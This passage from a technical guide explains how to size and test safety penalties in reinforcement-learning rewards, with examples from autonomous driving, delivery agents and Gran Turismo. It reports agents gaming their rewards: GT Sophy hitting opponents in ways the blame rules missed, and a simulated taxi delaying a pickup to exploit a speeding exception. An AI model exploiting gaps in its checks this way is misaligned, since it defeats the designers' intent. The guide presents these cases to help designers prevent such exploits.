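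The collision penalty has to exceed 150 ÷ 0.01 = 15,000 for a 1% risk of collision on one trip to count as worse than 30 trespasses. For a 0.1% risk, it has to exceed 150,000. Leahy and colleagues write that the deterministic assumption is easy to relax in practice, but when outcomes are random, a fixed set of penalties preserves the ranking only for risks above a certain level.

### Strict priority and two value functions

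An agent can also follow a ranking without converting it into penalties. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) builds on earlier work by Neufeld to train an agent with two value functions. One estimates the future task reward after each action, and the other the future number of violations. The agent considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward.

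Alcaraz gives the example of an autonomous taxi whose customer is standing by the road near a parking space. Stopping on the road is forbidden when there is parking nearby, and the speed limit is 50 km/h.

| Action | Expected task reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

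The taxi rules out stopping on the road and driving at 70 km/h, then drives at 50 km/h because that earns more reward than 30 km/h. A penalty of more than 40 per violation would lead to the same choice. Alcaraz objects to penalties because, if the task reward has no upper limit, the agent may find a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. With two value functions, no task reward can outweigh a violation, and the designer doesn't have to calculate how large a penalty must be.

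Discounting can still lower the priority of violations far in the future, so Alcaraz advises against discounting the violation estimates in tasks that end after a limited time.

A designer who puts avoiding violations ahead of reward still has to decide how violations compare with each other. If each violation counts as 1, the expected count per trip is 1 on the shortcut and 0.05 on the fast route. With the safe route closed, the delivery agent takes the fast route, the same mistake it makes with equal penalties. The designer can fix this by estimating collisions and trespasses separately and minimising collisions first. Alcaraz suggests such a ranking, or weights if the designer wants enough minor violations to outweigh a serious one.

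Abouelazm and colleagues object that a strict ranking can't represent two goals of equal importance. They suggest rulebooks, which arrange rules in a graph of priorities and have worked in planning software for self-driving cars.

Alcaraz also considers the objection that strict priority goes too far, because even a tiny reduction in violations outweighs any loss of task reward. Suppose the delivery agent's safe route earns 6 with a 0.1% collision risk, and a very slow route earns 0.5 with a 0.09% risk. The agent takes the slow route, giving up 55,000 in task reward for each collision it prevents. If it can stay in the depot, it does, because it then has no collisions. To keep the agent working, the designer would have to count a missed delivery as a violation.

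Estimation errors make this worse. A trained agent's predictions are never exact, so if it estimates 0.998 violations for one action and 0.999 for another, the difference may be noise. The agent still discards the second action, however much reward it would bring.

Alcaraz's remedy is a tolerance, δ. The agent keeps every action whose expected violations are within δ of the lowest, then picks the one with the highest reward. In the thesis's example, three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The agent picks the first with no tolerance and the second with δ = 0.3. Someone again has to choose a number, but δ is easier to understand than a penalty coefficient because it is measured in violations. The tolerance also applies to each decision separately, so an agent that accepts an extra 0.2 violations ten times can end up with two more violations than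 necessary.

Alcaraz tested the method on a taxi in a small grid, with two million learning steps. The strict agent learned to deliver its passenger while avoiding violations. On a map where cutting across one square of pavement saved a lot of time, it went the long way round, while an agent with a tolerance of 1 crossed the forbidden square and earned more reward. In another version, the rules let a late taxi with a passenger break the speed limit in the evening, and waiting without a passenger lost no reward. The strict agent learned to delay the pickup until evening so that it could speed. This broke no rule as written, and giving the rules strict priority can't correct a badly written exception.

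Penalties can also rank below speed. In an emergency, Tummala and Inclezan's car puts the rule against harming people first and travel time second, and uses penalty points only to choose between equally fast plans. In one test, it drove at 85 mph where the limit was 25, stopped for people crossing only because of that rule, and then drove at 45 mph where the limit was 15.

### How the Gran Turismo agent balanced its penalties

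Car racing shows why a designer may need several collision penalties at once. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained GT Sophy, an agent that beat four of the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. It earned reward for progress around the track and for passing opponents. Some contact between cars is normal in racing, but officials called stewards penalise drivers who cause serious collisions, using rules that are ambiguous and depend on context. The game's data recorded contact between cars, but not who was to blame.

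Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes a racing agent that at first lost reward for every collision, whoever caused it. The agent became too cautious, braking near opponents and giving way when they approached. To make the effect clearer, the team trained another agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

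The team then tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. It didn't have enough labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so it wrote rules by hand, based partly on conversations with stewards. With every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without a penalty. In a test about a week before its first public event, in July 2021, GT Sophy pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The test drivers said it would be thrown out of the event for driving like that.

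The final reward added up three penalties:

- a small penalty for any contact with another car;
- a penalty for running into the car in front, proportional to the square of the speed difference between the two cars;
- on one track, a further penalty for collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as hitting a car from the side on a straight.

The small penalty applied to every kind of contact, while the others penalised the worst collisions more heavily without discouraging the agent from racing close to other cars. Because the rear-end penalty depends on the speed difference, it is small when two fast cars barely touch. At the July event, GT Sophy's cars received two collision penalties and a warning, and the human drivers received one penalty. The humans won on team score, but an improved GT Sophy won in October.

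Wurman and colleagues later removed parts of the collision penalty and raced each resulting agent ten times against copies of the October version. The agents became more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. This is good evidence that the agent needed the penalties, including the one for any contact. It doesn't show that the weights were the best, because the researchers removed penalties instead of varying their sizes. They also counted all questionable collisions together, so a change that reduced rear-end collisions but caused more side impacts could go unnoticed. Singh and colleagues varied the weight of a penalty in Craftax, but each of their dilemmas involved only one kind of violation, so their results don't show how one kind trades off against another.

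A penalty for any contact made the early agent timid but not the final one. Sony AI attributes this to the final agent's better driving, which let it race close to others without hitting them, and to the better opponents it trained against. Agents that trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away and lost races. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. The same penalty weights can therefore make an agent timid or reckless depending on how it is trained, so a designer who copies them from another project can't expect the same behaviour.

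### Double counting

A single action can trigger several penalties. In Tummala and Inclezan's traffic example, a car drives at 45 mph into a road marked "Do not enter", where the speed limit is 15 mph. It gets 3 points for entering and 3 for speeding, for a total of 6. An earlier version of the framework counted this as one violation.

Adding the penalties is reasonable here because the car broke two rules that it could have broken separately, but it is less reasonable if the penalties are for the same harm. Suppose the delivery agent loses 140 for a collision, and the designer also subtracts 20 for sudden deceleration and 30 for leaving the lane. If a typical collision involves all three, the agent loses 190, so one collision counts as much as 38 trespasses instead of the intended 28. Near-miss penalties in some driving rewards have the same effect, since a car usually comes dangerously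 close to something just before hitting it.

Double counting can also hide a penalty that is too small. Suppose the collision penalty is 110 and a separate penalty for sudden deceleration subtracts 15 in every collision. The total of 125 is just above the break-even point, so the agent takes the safe route. If someone later removes the deceleration penalty to make the ride less hesitant, the total drops to 110 and the agent returns to the fast route. The designer may not think to check the collision penalty, because nobody changed it.

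One remedy is to apply only the largest penalty that an event triggers. However, the agent then gets no extra penalty for making an unavoidable collision worse in other ways, such as by also leaving its lane. The alternative is to keep all the penalties but set their sizes based on their total for a typical event. GT Sophy's reward fits this approach, because hitting the car in front could trigger all three penalties and the team wanted to penalize such collisions more than ordinary contact. Either way, the designer needs a list of every penalty that each kind of event can trigger.

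### When the detector misses some violations more than others

Missed violations lower the average penalty per violation in proportion to the share missed, as with the sensor that registered only half of all collisions. If some kinds of violation are missed more often than others, their relative penalties change too. For example, if the delivery agent's location data reveals every trespass but its bump sensor registers only some collisions, the average penalty for a collision falls relative to that for a trespass.

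| Share of collisions detected | Average collision penalty | Trespasses equal to one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 140 | 28 |
| 50% | 70 | 14 |
| 10% | 14 | 2.8 |
| 3% | 4.2 | 0.84 |

In the last row, a trespass lowers the agent's return more than a collision does, although the listed penalty for a collision is still 28 times as large. A 3% detection rate is plausible, because a sensor built to register hard impacts could easily miss nearly every light contact with a cyclist. The agent's route changes even if the sensor misses far fewer collisions, because the average penalty falls below the break-even point of 120 once more than about one in seven goes undetected.

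If the sensor misses collisions at random, the designer can divide the penalty by the detection rate. At 50%, a penalty of 280 restores the average of 140, though the agent learns from fewer and larger penalties. This doesn't work if the sensor always misses the same kind of collision. If it registers every front impact and no side impacts, raising the penalty discourages only front impacts, and the agent may learn to drive in ways that cause side impacts instead. The overall detection rate also falls as the agent changes its behaviour, so the rate the designer measured before training is no longer correct.

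GT Sophy exploited a gap of this kind when its reward penalised only collisions that the hand-written rules blamed on it. The team closed the gap by penalising any contact, which the game could always detect. Designers of other systems can likewise put a small penalty on a broad event that the detector registers reliably and add larger penalties for serious cases that are harder to recognise.

The broad penalty also applies when the agent has done nothing wrong. GT Sophy, for example, was penalised for collisions that other drivers caused. These happen only when other cars are close, so if the penalty is too large, the agent avoids other cars, as GT Sophy did when it pulled over to let them pass.

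## Testing a penalised reward before and after training

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training an agent on it, by imagining a few episodes, calculating each one's return by hand, and checking that better episodes have higher returns. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed eight checks for rewards, including two of this kind, and applied them to published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and fully reconstructed the rewards from ten. For nine of those ten, they had to write to the rewards' designers to get details missing from the papers.

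### A crash halfway or a parked car

The simplest check compares two episodes. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, so it should have the higher return. The comparison was possible for nine of the rewards, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return.

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture that covers this work, Knox shows how easily this happens. If a car gains 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, it ends with 3, while a parked car ends with 0. One of the seven rewards, from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues, gives at most 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision. A car that drives at 80 km/h for eleven steps and then crashes gains more than it loses.

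The result of this check depends on the length of the episode. Suppose a delivery agent earns 12 for each fast trip, loses 140 for a collision and gets 0 for staying in the depot. If it crashes on its first trip, its return is 12 − 140 = −128, which is worse than staying in the depot. But if an episode is a day of 30 fast trips and the agent crashes on the fifteenth, its return is 15 × 12 − 140 = 40, even if the crash ends the day. A designer should therefore run the check on the longest episode the agent will face.

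### The break-even accident rate

A reward can rank single episodes correctly and still make frequent crashes worthwhile. In another of Knox's examples, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. But a car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

The designer can measure this by finding the accident rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. Suppose each kilometre earns 100, every trip is 1 km long, and a crash comes halfway and subtracts P. A trip with a crash is worth 50 − P and a trip without one 100. If the car crashes on a share q of its trips, driving is worth the same as parking when

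q × (50 − P) + (1 − q) × 100 = 0

which rearranges to

P = 100 × (1/q − 1/2)

The car drives 1 − q/2 km per trip on average and crashes q times, so the distance it covers per crash is K = 1/q − 1/2. The break-even penalty is therefore

P = 100 × K

or the reward for K kilometres. The penalty has to cancel everything the car earns between one crash and the next. (The length of the trip cancels out, so the formula also holds for longer trips.) A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive 100,000 km per crash needs a penalty of 10 million.

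Knox and colleagues calculated this rate for the nine rewards and compared it with the accident rates of American drivers. Under all nine, including the two that ranked the parked car above the crash, a car that crashed as often as a drunk 16- to 17-year-old driver would still have earned more by driving than by staying parked. One of those two, published by Isele and colleagues in 2018, gives 1 for getting across a junction and −10 for a collision. If we ignore its small deduction for time, trying to cross is worth as much as waiting when one attempt in eleven ends in a crash.

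An agent also chooses between ways of driving, so agents trained on these rewards did not necessarily drive like drunk teenagers. Suppose that, before crash penalties, careful driving earns 100 per km with one crash per 100,000 km, and reckless driving earns 110 per km with one crash per 1,000 km. Any crash penalty above about 10,100 makes careful driving the better choice. That threshold is roughly a thousandth of 10 million.

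The larger penalty matters when careful driving isn't possible. Suppose that in thick fog the best the car can manage is one crash per 1,000 km. With a penalty of 20,000, it still earns 100 − 20 = 80 per km, so it keeps driving. With a penalty of 10 million, it stays parked. A penalty can therefore be large enough to make the car learn careful driving but far too small to make it stop when it can't drive safely. The designer can use the break-even accident rate to work out when the car will stop driving, and can compare two ways of driving to work out which one it will learn.

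### Why the right penalty can stop the agent from learning

A penalty of 10 million is too large for training a new agent. An agent that crashes once per kilometre earns 100 and loses 10 million for each kilometre it drives, so it would have to crash 100,000 times less often before driving earned more than parking. It will probably learn to park long before that. If it does keep driving, the update from one crash can outweigh what it learned from thousands of kilometres of ordinary driving.

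Knox and colleagues propose separating the reward that defines the task from the one used in training. The true reward, including the penalty of 10 million, describes what the designer wants and should stay fixed. During training, the designer can temporarily put a smaller weight on crashes and raise it towards the true one, which is a penalty schedule with a known end point. The designer can also score every version of the agent on the true reward, so that a lenient training penalty doesn't make a reckless agent look better than it is.

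The separation solves only part of the problem, because raising the weight gradually gives a good driver no more crashes to learn from.

Later papers describe the same conflict. According to *Adaptive Curriculum Learning With Successor Features for Imbalanced Compositional Reward Functions*, agents often optimise only the dominant part of a badly balanced reward, for instance by avoiding all action so that nothing unsafe can happen. The paper addresses this with a curriculum, which divides training into stages. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) also use a curriculum for rewards with conflicting terms in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*.

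### The same arithmetic on newer rewards

The survey covers papers up to about 2021, but anyone can run the two checks on newer rewards from their published weights.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a simulated car 1 for reaching its goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision. A car that crashes once and never arrives scores −0.75, less than the 0 a parked car scores. But cars in this simulator can keep driving after a collision, and one that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25. A car that always arrives scores higher on average than a parked car if it averages fewer than about 1.33 collisions per trip.

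*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) adds 25 to the reward for arriving, subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle, and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these amounts alone, a car would have to hit a pedestrian or cyclist on more than 62% of its trips before staying parked scored higher. The paper also rewards speed and progress, which favours driving even more. This calculation covers only the reward, and a separate limit on collisions could still deter them.

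*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) gives a car 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches and subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is the speed in metres per second. To get a varied population of drivers, Sisask et al. draw C at random between 0 and 1 and tell the agent its value. Even at C = 1, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts only 2, the reward for eight waypoints. Counting only these two terms, a car that crashes at that speed after its ninth waypoint scores more than one that stays parked.

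Some rewards can also favour an agent that does nothing. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision among the reward terms in use. A parked car gets this bonus until the episode ends, so the designer also has to check that arriving safely scores more than never setting off.

All these calculations should use the reward the agent receives. Knox's lecture gives the example of a reward of 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the break-even crash rate rises from about one trip in a million to one in two.

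### Ranking more than two outcomes

A reward can rank the right option first and still rank the others in the wrong order. Suppose the delivery agent's designer would prefer it to stay in the depot rather than trespass, and to trespass rather than risk a collision.

| Designer's ranking | Value with penalties of 5 and 140 | Value with penalties of 20 and 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe route | 6 | 6 |
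| 2. Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Shortcut | 5 | −10 |
| 4. Fast route | 5 | −238 |

Both pairs of penalties make the safe route best. But with penalties of 5 and 140, only three of the six comparisons match the designer's preferences. The depot scores below both the shortcut and the fast route, which tie. If the safe route closes, the agent will act on these values.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for this kind of agreement, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how closely a reward's ranking of possible behaviour matches a person's, and can distinguish two rewards that have the same best policy but rank other behaviour differently. In a user study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners who saw the score while tuning a reward produced agents that succeeded more often, and they rated the mental workload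 30% lower. They still revised their designs 40 times. The score depends on which examples people rank, so a rare collision that nobody includes won't affect it.

A program can also search for episodes that the designer did not think of. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the car and its reward as a formal model and uses the tool UPPAAL to look for violations of stated requirements. One requirement is that the comfort reward falls when acceleration or turning exceeds 80% of its maximum. Another is that nothing can compensate for lost safety reward. An ordinary subtractive penalty fails this second requirement by design. When a requirement fails, the tool returns a counterexample that the designer can study before training starts. These results apply to the model, so their reliability depends on how accurately the model describes the car.

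Knox and colleagues' remaining checks take more judgement. A designer looks for loopholes, outcomes the reward omits, and terms that count the same thing twice. Another warning sign is reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour the designer thinks will help, such as staying near the centre of the lane, rather than the outcome itself. The last two signs are trial-and-error tuning and an incomplete published description.

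In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive way to validate driving rewards. They object that driving is too complex for anyone to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in any situation, and suggest starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenarios. This is a fair criticism of the search for loopholes, but it applies less to the parked-car comparison, which needs only a few numbers.

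### Measuring the trained agent

After training, the designer should count violations separately by type and severity, because the total can fall while serious violations rise. The counts should come from an independent record where possible, since a penalty deters only the violations its detector registers. Averages can also hide very bad episodes, as the Craftax experiments showed.

*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) records a cost of 1 for every time step in which a car is in collision, separately from the driving reward. Like a per-step penalty, the total cost mostly reflects how long collisions last, so the designer also needs the number of collisions and some measure of how hard each one was.

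An agent that has no collisions in a test may still have one later. If it completes n independent trips without a collision, the designer can be about 95% confident that its true collision rate is below 3/n per trip. A hundred trips without a collision are compatible with a rate of nearly 3%. To show with the same confidence that a car crashes less than once per 100,000 km, the designer needs about 300,000 km without a crash, and more if the car crashes during the test.

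Task success also needs separating from violations. The table shows three invented delivery agents after 100 trips each.

| | Corner-cutting agent | Careful agent | Idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| Trips without a violation | 40 | 98 | 100 |
| Success among those trips | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| Trips with a delivery and no violation | 35 | 79 | 0 |

The success rate among violation-free trips shows that the idle agent delivers nothing, despite its perfect safety record. But this rate is higher for the corner-cutting agent than for the careful one, because the corner-cutting agent breaks rules on the hard trips and so only its easy trips are counted. The share of all trips that end in a delivery without a violation correctly ranks the careful agent higher.

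The designer should keep tracking measures of activity, as during a penalty sweep, such as distance per hour or the share of time at a standstill. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (2022) describes a driving reward with a term that is high whenever the risk in the scene is low. The researchers found that this term dominated the reward and stayed large even if the car applied its emergency brakes continuously. Such a car would look successful if judged by return alone, as did the cars that waited at green lights under Roach's reward.

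### Changing the rewards or editing an episode

To see how close a penalty is to break-even, the designer can double the task rewards, leave the penalties unchanged, and continue training. For a subtractive penalty, this has the same effect on the best policy as halving every penalty. Doubling moved the delivery agent to the fast route when the penalties were 5 and 140, but the agent stayed on the safe route when they were 20 and 5,000.

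Doubling the task rewards and the penalties together is a useful control. Knox points out in a lecture that rescaling the whole reward leaves the best policies unchanged. If the agent's behaviour changes anyway, the designer should suspect clipping or a learning rate that suits only one scale of reward. With a purely multiplicative penalty, doubling the task rewards alone is enough.

Knox and colleagues also suggest editing an undesirable act out of an episode and comparing the returns. If the edited episode scores lower, the reward favours the violation. The edit has to include what the agent would have done instead. For example, a trip across private land returns 7 after a trespass penalty of 3. Deleting only the trespass would raise the return to 10, but the agent can't get 10 without crossing the land. The realistic alternative, the safe route, returns 6, so the reward favours trespassing.

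Comparing a trip that includes an accident with the same trip without it can give false reassurance. With a collision penalty of 20, a fast trip scores 12 without a collision and −8 with one. The reward seems to discourage collisions, yet the fast route averages 11 and the agent keeps taking it. The designer has to compare driving fast with not driving fast, using average scores that include trips with and without collisions.

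A further test is to train a different algorithm on the same reward. Knox's lecture reports a survey in which 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In a related user study, participants wrote rewards for an agent that had to find food and water in a small grid, and 68% fitted their reward too closely to the algorithm they were testing. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm but finally chose another that scored 1,031 with it. For 53% of the submitted rewards, the best policies under the reward also did badly when the food and water were further apart. The experiment did not involve safety penalties, but a designer who tunes a penalty on one algorithm and one map runs the same risk.

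### From symptoms to causes

Several faults produce similar behaviour, so the table gives a likely cause for each symptom, to confirm before changing the reward.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Design choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Violations continue, and a safer policy scores lower | The penalty is below break-even, or a safety factor can't remove enough reward | Size or form of the penalty |
| Violations continue, but a safer policy scores higher | The agent has too little experience of a rare violation | Length of training, or a penalty on an earlier and more frequent event |
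| A larger penalty changes nothing | Clipping, a floor or group normalisation hides the increase | Processing of rewards before learning |
| Few violations and little activity | Penalties outweigh the task reward, or standing still earns reward | Upper limit on the penalty, task reward or penalty schedule |
| Episodes end unusually early | Ending the episode stops further negative rewards | Terminal penalty or survival bonus |
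| One kind of violation falls and a worse one rises | The ratio between penalties is wrong | Severity weights |
| Low average violations but some very bad episodes | The cost measures only an average | Definition of the cost per episode |
| Doubling the task rewards brings violations back | The penalty is only just above break-even | Size of the penalty, or a safety factor |
| Clean logs but violations in an independent record | The detector misses them | Detector, or a broader event to penalise |
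| High return but the task fails | The reward pays for something other than the result | Task reward |

An agent whose return stays near zero may have learned to do nothing, or it may have failed to learn. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two automated design systems, Eureka and URDP, generated for 20 tasks with robot hands. Between 13% and 21% of the rewards gave no useful learning signal, so both return and success stayed near zero. Another 5% to 10% led to high returns while the task failed. These were not safety penalties, so the rates may differ for a penalised reward.

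To tell the two apart, the designer can script or record one successful episode and score it. If it scores lower than doing nothing, the penalties are too large or the task reward is too small. If it scores much higher, the reward already favours success over doing nothing, and the agent has not found the successful behaviour. A demonstration or an easier starting task is then more likely to help than a new penalty.
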